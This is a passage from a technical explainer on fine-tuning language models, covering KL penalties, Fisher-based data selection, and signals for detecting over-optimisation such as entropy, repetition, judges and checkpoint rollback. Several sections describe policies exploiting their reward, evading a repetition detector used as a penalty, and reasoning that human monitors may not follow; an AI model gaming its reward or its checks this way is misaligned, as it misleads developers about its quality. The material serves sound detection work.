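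A standard approximation explains when this happens. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use it to calculate the forward KL that a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, causes on a set of prompts $R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_R \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F_R\,\Delta\theta$$

$F_R$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's responses to those prompts are to each direction of change in the weights. In the earlier example, news questions are 5 times as sensitive to the shared weight as mathematics problems, so a small change to it causes 25 times as much KL on news. This ratio is the same for every run that makes only a small change to this weight, so ranking those runs by KL on mathematics also ranks them by KL on news. After the larger change in the table, the ratio is more than 800.

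The ranking can fail when runs change different weights. For example, one run may change a weight that affects only news questions while another does not, and the two will look identical on mathematics. This is less likely with models trained on similar data with similar methods than with Kini's three models, whose developers used different data, methods and starting points.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly tested knowledge and skills, while Kini and colleagues tested refusals and toxic language. A model can keep its accuracy on multiple-choice questions but write much more offensive text. The direction of KL also matters, because the forward KL that predicted forgetting barely rises when a model occasionally produces text the original model would almost never write.

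A developer comparing runs of one recipe can therefore check for signs of forgetting with little compute by measuring KL on the training task. To find out how far the model has moved on other prompts, the developer still has to sample responses to them.

### What a penalty on the training examples protects

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a penalty on the training examples can also protect its behaviour on other prompts. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 other aspects of the models' behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction.

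SFT changed these scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points and RLVR by 1.5. After SFT, scores rose about as often as they fell. The RLVR runs also used a KL penalty (coefficient 0.005) and lower learning rates than SFT, so the gap doesn't come only from training on the models' own responses.

The team then added a KL penalty, calculated from the full next-token distributions, to SFT for two of the models. The table gives the average change across 112 detailed scores and the number of scores that clearly changed from the original model.

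| KL coefficient | Average change (percentage points) | Clearly changed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, but weak ones had little effect. SFT with the penalty still preserved behaviour less well than RLVR. Elcock and colleagues warn against relying on early stopping, because much of the change can occur by the time the model has learned the new task. After training on mathematics, one model's instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last.

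The penalty kept the model closer to the original, which reduced the improvements as well as the damage. It also used more memory, so each GPU could process only one example at a time instead of four. The paper doesn't report how much the penalty lowered accuracy in mathematics or programming, so readers can't judge whether halving the drift was worth it. Each figure also comes from single training runs that weren't repeated with different random seeds.

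### A penalty on general chat

Developers can instead calculate the penalty on the prompts they want to protect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* while training Qwen3-8B to predict its own behaviour. They showed the model one of its earlier conversations and a proposed edit to the prompt, then asked for a yes or no answer on whether the edit would have changed its response. Training on this task could also change how the model behaved in ordinary conversations, making the answers it was trained on out of date.

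The team applied the SFT loss only to the yes-or-no answers. On 1% of the training samples, they added a KL penalty relative to the original model, computed on general conversations from the WildChat dataset. After training, the KL on conversations outside the training set was 0.03, which the team compare to the effect of storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The model also kept its ability to reason at length before answering, which ordinary SFT on this task weakened.

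Penalising so few samples should add little computation. The team had hoped the penalty would improve the model's predictions, but it didn't. They call the experiment preliminary and don't report the KL of the run without the penalty, so the size of the reduction is unknown. If the KL of 0.03 is an average per token, as seems likely, it still adds up to 15 nats over a 500-token response.

This task was also unusually easy to separate from ordinary conversation, because the new behaviour was a one-word answer to a distinctive question. Learning a new way of reasoning may require changing weights that affect many conversations, and the penalty would then discourage changes that the training needs.

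### Choosing the training data

*SAFE-DRIFT* controls drift through the choice of training examples and leaves the loss unchanged. A developer supplies a few good examples of the new task, a large pool of possible training data, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. The method looks for the update that improves the new task most while keeping the estimated KL on the reference prompts below a budget $\rho$. When this budget and a limit on the size of the update both bind, the best update is

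$$\Delta\theta^* \propto -(F_R + \alpha I)^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss and $\alpha$ depends on the budget. Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the update in directions that would strongly affect the reference prompts.

In an example with two weights, the new task depends equally on both, so that $g = (1, 1)$, and the reference prompts are 100 times as sensitive to one weight as to the other, with Fisher values of 100 and 1. An ordinary gradient step of length 0.1 lowers the new task's loss by about 0.14 and causes 0.25 nats of drift on the reference prompts. With $\alpha = 1$, a step of the same length lowers the loss by 0.10 and causes 0.005 nats of drift. This second step achieves about 71% of the improvement with 2% of the drift because it changes almost only the less sensitive weight. If the new task depended only on the sensitive weight, the two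 steps would be identical, and setting $\alpha = 1$ would not reduce drift.

Jung and colleagues then select training examples whose combined gradient is close to this update, and fine-tune the model on them. A full Fisher matrix for a language model is far too large to store, so they estimate it in a small subspace, using the original model's responses to the reference prompts. They tested the method on programming, medical questions, emotional-support conversations and instruction following. They report that it was competitive with other selection methods on the new tasks and did less damage to the behaviours they had chosen to protect.

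The budget also limits how much more common any unwanted output can become, through the same Pinsker's inequality that limited the gain in reward. The drift on the reference prompts must stay within 0.0002 nats to guarantee that the average probability of an unwanted output rises by no more than one percentage point. This guarantee covers only the average over the reference prompts, so responses to a rare type of prompt within the set could still change much more.

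Selecting data this way requires extra computation before training, since the developer has to calculate gradients for the candidate examples, the task and the reference prompts. The method also chooses the data only once, using an approximation that is valid only for small updates, and a long training run can move the model too far for the approximation to hold. Developers would still need to measure KL after training, both on the reference prompts and on prompts outside that set.

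## Detecting an over-optimised model

The reward rises whether a policy is improving or exploiting the reward, so developers need other measurements to detect over-optimisation. Training software logs some of these at every step for almost no extra compute. Independent scores and checks on sampled text take more work, so teams use them less often.

### Signals in the training log

KL is the most direct measure of drift. Lambert says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A slow climb is much weaker evidence of a problem, since KL also rose in his healthy run without a penalty. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, checks whether drift is speeding up by comparing the average KL in the newer half of a recent window with the average in the older half. If KL spikes suddenly, he advises looking at the batch that caused it. Monitoring KL can still miss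 a harmful change that needs only a few nats, or nonsense too rare to appear in a batch.

The software also logs entropy, averaged over all positions in the batch. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) considers this the best early warning. A fall towards zero can mean the policy has stopped exploring, and a steep rise can mean its text is turning random. But entropy also falls when a model becomes rightly confident, and its healthy level differs between runs. The entropy of Verma's first search agent started at 0.188 nats per token and fell to 0.070 as the agent stalled. The entropy of a later, more successful version settled between 0.73 and 0.64.

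Developers can detect padding, loops and answers that never end by tracking response length. Suppose 95 responses have 400 tokens each, and 5 loop until they reach a limit of 4,000. The average length is 580 tokens, but the average for responses that ended on their own is still 400, and the gap between these averages is a sign of looping. Von Csefalvay recommends investigating when average length changes by more than 30% from the SFT model's, or when more than 20% of responses hit the limit. If the SFT model's average was 400 tokens, the average has risen by 45%, but only 5% of responses hit the limit, so a developer who tracked only the share of responses hitting the limit would miss the problem.

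Longer responses can also be a sign of progress, as in R1-Zero's training. Verma tracks tokens per correct answer, which rises when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

In GRPO, a group of responses to one prompt provides a learning signal only if their rewards differ. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of zero, and rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have one of 0.5. The standard deviation can fall because responses have become identical or because the prompts are too easy or too hard. Verma describes a mathematics run in which the loss was zero on 70% of steps, yet the model learned steadily from the rest.

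The spread of rewards has to be measured within each group of responses to the same prompt. If all responses to half the prompts score 1 and all responses to the other half score 0, the standard deviation over the batch is 0.5, although no group provides any signal. TRL logs either the group or the batch standard deviation, depending on a setting.

The gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over all weights, measures the size of the update a batch would produce. It often spikes before a breakdown, and it drops to almost zero when groups of responses have identical rewards. Training code commonly scales gradients with a norm above 1.0 down to 1.0, so developers need to log the norm before this scaling. A steady norm is only weak evidence that training is healthy, because a policy can exploit its reward through many small, regular updates.

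### Signals in sampled text

Repeated n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens, are a simple test for loops:

$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

A 400-token response contains 397 sequences of four tokens. If its first half repeats nothing and its second half is a ten-token phrase written 20 times, 210 of those sequences are distinct, so the repeated share is 47%. A test based on this share misses loops that change a word or two each time, and it gives false alarms on code, tables and algebra.

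Compression detects repetition of any length. Developers divide the size of a text by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, and repetitive text gives a high ratio. Compressing many responses together also shows whether they share a template. However, gzip can't match passages more than 32 kilobytes apart. Random text gives a low ratio, so a developer watching only for high ratios could mistake it for healthy variety.

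The reference model can also score the policy's text. The average negative log-probability per token under the reference model equals the policy's entropy plus its KL, by the formula that split the KL penalty into two terms. Random text is easy to spot because it scores high, but a fall in entropy can cancel a rise in KL. If entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.10 nats per token while KL rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the score stays at 0.55 although the policy has changed a great deal. Loops can even lower the score, because the reference model also gives their continuation a high probability.

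Developers detect unwanted language switches by running language identification software on each sentence and tracking the share of sentences in a language the prompt doesn't call for. Labelling whole responses would hide short switches, and labelling single words is unreliable for names, formulas and code. Developers find stray symbols by counting characters outside the expected scripts and punctuation, but this count also rises with legitimate mathematics and emoji, and it misses nonsense made of English words.

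| Measurement | In a loop | In random text | In a fluent false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-grams | High | Low | Normal |
| Compression ratio | High | Low | Normal |
| Surprise under the reference model | Often low | High | Often normal |
| Text in the wrong language | Normal | Often high | Normal |
| Unusual characters | Normal | Often high | Normal |

These figures are easier to interpret alongside the reference model's figures on the same prompts. Developers should also record how many responses exceed a limit, because a few broken responses barely change an average.

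### Independent checks

When a model exploits its reward in fluent text, text statistics stay almost unchanged, so detecting the problem requires a second measure of quality. The quickest one to run is a reward model trained on separate comparisons. Developers can use the reference model's responses to put both reward models' scores on the same scale, then check whether the training score rises above the other. This check misses errors that both reward models share, as did Bai's experiment with two halves of the data.

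Human raters can notice faults nobody thought to measure, but they are slow and have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Language models are cheaper judges. Developers usually ask them to compare the policy's response with the reference model's, then swap the order and ask again, because some judges favour the response shown first.

Evaluators can test whether a model's ability has improved by using benchmarks that played no part in its training. One of Verma's search agents kept a training reward of 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Evaluators can help explain such gaps by checking the agent's search logs to see whether it used the evidence it found or only searched more.

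The same benchmark can show a gain or a loss from training, depending on its settings. After GRPO training that updated all its weights, Verma's Qwen3-14B model scored 10 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, or three more problems out of 30. But when the model reasoned at length before answering, it scored 23.6 points lower than before training.

Testing a model with one attempt per question can also hide a loss of variety. In another of Verma's comparisons, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered by about three points the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

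### The failure catalogue in *What Broke & Why*

Verma's book, also titled *What Broke & Why*, lists training failures with their warning signs, the steps at which they tend to appear, and suggested fixes. These six failures are the most relevant to over-optimisation and collapse.

| Failure | Warning signs | Steps | Suggested fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05; responses become identical; KL spikes | 20–50 | Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov, a small entropy bonus, a lower learning rate |
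| Identical rewards within groups | Spread falls to zero; gradient norm drops | 30–80 | Larger groups, partial credit, prompts of suitable difficulty |
| Repetition | Reward holds or rises; KL rises; a judge's scores fall | 50–150 | A KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty |
| Late collapse | About 80 stable steps, then a sudden fall | 80–200 | A learning rate that decays, early stopping |
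| Length bias | Responses lengthen; accuracy levels off | 100–200 | Averaging the loss within each response, a length cap |
| Drift from the reference model | Reward and KL rise; held-out scores fall | 100–300 | A KL coefficient of at least 0.001, earlier stopping |

Clip-Cov removes the update for the very small share of tokens where high probability and high credit coincide most strongly. According to the covariance formula for entropy, these tokens reduce entropy the most.

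The catalogue draws mainly on runs by one person, Verma. They include five versions of a Qwen3-4B search agent, six of a Qwen3-14B coding agent, and six variants of a run on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and Verma often changed several settings between versions, so the step ranges are rough descriptions of a few runs.

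The catalogue's step ranges don't always fit even its own runs. Entropy collapse took about 30 steps in the first coding run but 250 in the first search run. The catalogue gives a range of 80 to 200 steps for late collapse, but Verma's example, the fifth coding run, failed at steps 18 to 22. The number of updates before a failure depends on the learning rate, batch size and task, so another team has little reason to expect the same timing.

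To correct length bias, Verma averages the loss within each response so that long answers don't gain extra weight. But DAPO abandoned that kind of averaging because it barely discouraged long stretches of gibberish. The better choice may depend on whether the long responses in a run are mostly correct or mostly broken.

Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. In the first coding run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. At a constant rate of decline, it would have crossed 0.10 at about step 25, so this rule would have triggered an alarm at about step 34, after the collapse. In the successful search agent, entropy could have fallen by 86% from 0.73 before reaching the threshold. An alarm triggered by a large fall from the run's own recent entropy would come earlier in both cases.

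The suggested KL limit is about 0.5. Von Csefalvay's monitoring code uses the same number, but this is weak confirmation because 0.5 is only a default that the code applies to several different metrics. One of them tracks the KL between successive policies, not the KL from the reference model.

The limit of 0.5 nats also needs to specify whether it applies per response or per token. A per-response limit would have stopped Ziegler's runs far below their targets of 6 and 10 nats, while a per-token limit would have let Sabbaghi's models go past 0.3 nats, where their helpfulness nearly collapsed. Verma calls these limits starting points and advises developers to measure their own, which is safer than adopting them unchanged.

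### Scoring the readability of reasoning

Developers can ask people or a language model to grade how easy a chain of thought is to follow. Grades depend on the instructions and the grader, so developers should mix in texts of known quality, such as clear solutions and the same solutions with their words shuffled. If the grader gives both similar grades, its grades for the policy mean little. Faulty serving software can also cause low grades, as the rerun of R1 suggests, so developers should repeat the test with another set-up before concluding that training caused them.

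Developers can also use Sullivan and Koller's test, in which a reader model tries to reach the policy's answer from part of the policy's reasoning. If the reader also sees the question, developers need to compare its success rate with how often it reaches that answer from the question alone. For example, if the reader reaches the policy's answer 60% of the time from the question alone and 85% of the time with half the reasoning added, only the 25-point increase is evidence that the reasoning is readable.

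This test can still overstate or understate how readable the text is. A reader may do well because the answer appears early in the policy's output, even if the rest is unreadable, and a weak reader may fail on reasoning that a person would understand. Language models can also follow compressed text that people can't, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a human monitor could follow it.

A judge that has changed in the same way as the policy may rate the policy's idiosyncratic vocabulary as clear. In Sullivan and Koller's Qwen runs, models trained the same way followed the RLVR reasoning much better than the SFT reasoning, while outside readers found almost no difference. A developer who used only the related models as judges would have concluded that RLVR had made the reasoning far more readable.

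Developers can guard against changes in a judge's standards by keeping an old version frozen, adding a judge from another model family, and having people read a sample. If a team does update its judge, it should regrade the same archived texts. Higher marks for unchanged texts show that the judge has become more lenient.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Suppose a team trains a chat model against a reward model and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. An independent judge compares each checkpoint with the reference model on the same 500 prompts.

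| Step | Training reward | KL per response (nats) | Entropy per token (nats) | Repeated 4-grams | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.52 | 3% | 58% |
| 200 | 1.3 | 14 | 0.44 | 4% | 64% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 25 | 0.33 | 6% | 63% |
| 400 | 2.2 | 48 | 0.18 | 15% | 55% |
| 500 | 2.9 | 95 | 0.07 | 38% | 41% |

The team should keep the checkpoint from step 200. Step 500 has the highest training reward, but the judge prefers the original model to it more often than not. Steps 200 and 300 have almost the same win rate, and with 500 prompts each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Step 200 is the better choice because it has moved less from the original model and its output is more varied and less repetitive. To find the best stopping point more precisely, the team can save and test more checkpoints between steps 100 and 300.

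An entropy limit of 0.10 would have given no warning until after step 400, when quality had already fallen. KL alone would not have identified the peak in quality either, since it rose throughout. The team can use the combination of rising KL, falling entropy and growing repetition to decide where to look, and the win rate to decide which model is better.

Small tests make this choice unreliable. With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for 500 questions. Verma chose a search-agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark. The checkpoint scored 55.6% on a test with 500 questions and 44.0% on a later one, a difference that Verma has not resolved.

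Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The team should therefore test the step 200 checkpoint once more, on prompts that were not used to choose it.

If training resumes from step 200 with the same reward, the policy will probably make the same mistakes. A new reward model trained on the repetitive responses would address the cause. An entropy bonus might restore variety, but Ziegler's team found that it can produce text that is more varied but still incoherent.

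### Rolling back after entropy collapse

A restart with more exploration makes more sense when the reward is sound but the policy has stopped trying new approaches. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a restart while training a research agent built on Qwen3.5-9B. The agent searches the web and examines images, using tools for up to 75 turns per task. From step 6, generating the responses for one training step averaged 25 minutes, so continuing a stalled run took a lot of time.

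The team look for a sharp fall in entropy while the outcome score stays flat. With $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ as the recent averages of entropy and outcome score at update $u$, the rule is

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a.$$

Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. The window $w$ and the two tolerances set the rule's sensitivity. Requiring a plateau avoids interrupting a run in which entropy is falling because the policy is learning. Verma likewise treats low entropy alone as a warning, and stops a run only if rewards within groups have also lost their spread and held-out scores have stopped improving.

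After the original run collapsed, the team restored the weights and optimiser state from the step 20 checkpoint. They raised the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Entropy eventually recovered. KL grew more slowly and validation scores were higher than in the original continuation.

At step 25, the agent scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual web research, with up to 75 turns. Tang, Zhang and colleagues report 35.7% with a limit of 50 turns, so comparing the 42.3% with a score from a 50-turn test would exaggerate the benefit of the rollback.

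The result is encouraging, but it comes from one rescued run. The team changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so the run doesn't show which change helped. A restart also samples new responses, so some of the improvement could be luck. Repeating the restart several times, with and without the new settings, would separate these explanations.

If the team in the chat-model example had used the independent win rate as the outcome score, the rule could have triggered between steps 200 and 300, when entropy fell by a quarter and the win rate barely changed. The rule would not have helped if they had used training reward, because that reward never stopped rising.

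### When a detector becomes a reward

Counting repeated n-grams detects loops because loops normally repeat text exactly. If training penalises repeated n-grams, the policy can lower the penalty either by no longer looping or by changing a word in each repetition. Training tends to favour whichever change is easier to learn, so a low count afterwards no longer shows that the text is free of loops.

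Suppose that 10% of responses are bad, and a detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It flags 13.5% of all responses, and only 1.2% of those that pass are bad. The team then trains against the detector. This halves bad responses to 5%, but the detector now flags only a tenth of them, so 4.7% of the responses that pass are bad, about four times the earlier share. The share of all responses flagged drops to 5.3%, which looks like a large improvement even though more bad responses now pass.

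Entropy can become an unreliable signal in the same way. In two of Verma's search runs, an entropy bonus kept entropy high but turned the text into noise, so high entropy no longer indicated useful exploration.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues penalised their agent for repeated searches and for stock phrases that signal stalled reasoning. They checked for a plateau using the outcome score before these penalties were applied, so that the penalties wouldn't distort the check. But that score is still the main part of the reward, so a policy that learned to exploit the scorer's errors could keep raising it. The scorer was Qwen3.8-27B, which had also been the agent's teacher for the first five steps. It compared answers with known correct ones, which reduces the risk that the agent and scorer share mistakes but doesn't remove it.

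Penalising a fault in training can still be worthwhile, since users benefit if the fault becomes rarer. The team then needs another way to detect it. For example, after penalising n-grams, it could use human readers. Choosing checkpoints by a detector's score also optimises against the detector, but much less than training does, because the team picks from only a few models and the policy receives no gradient from the score.
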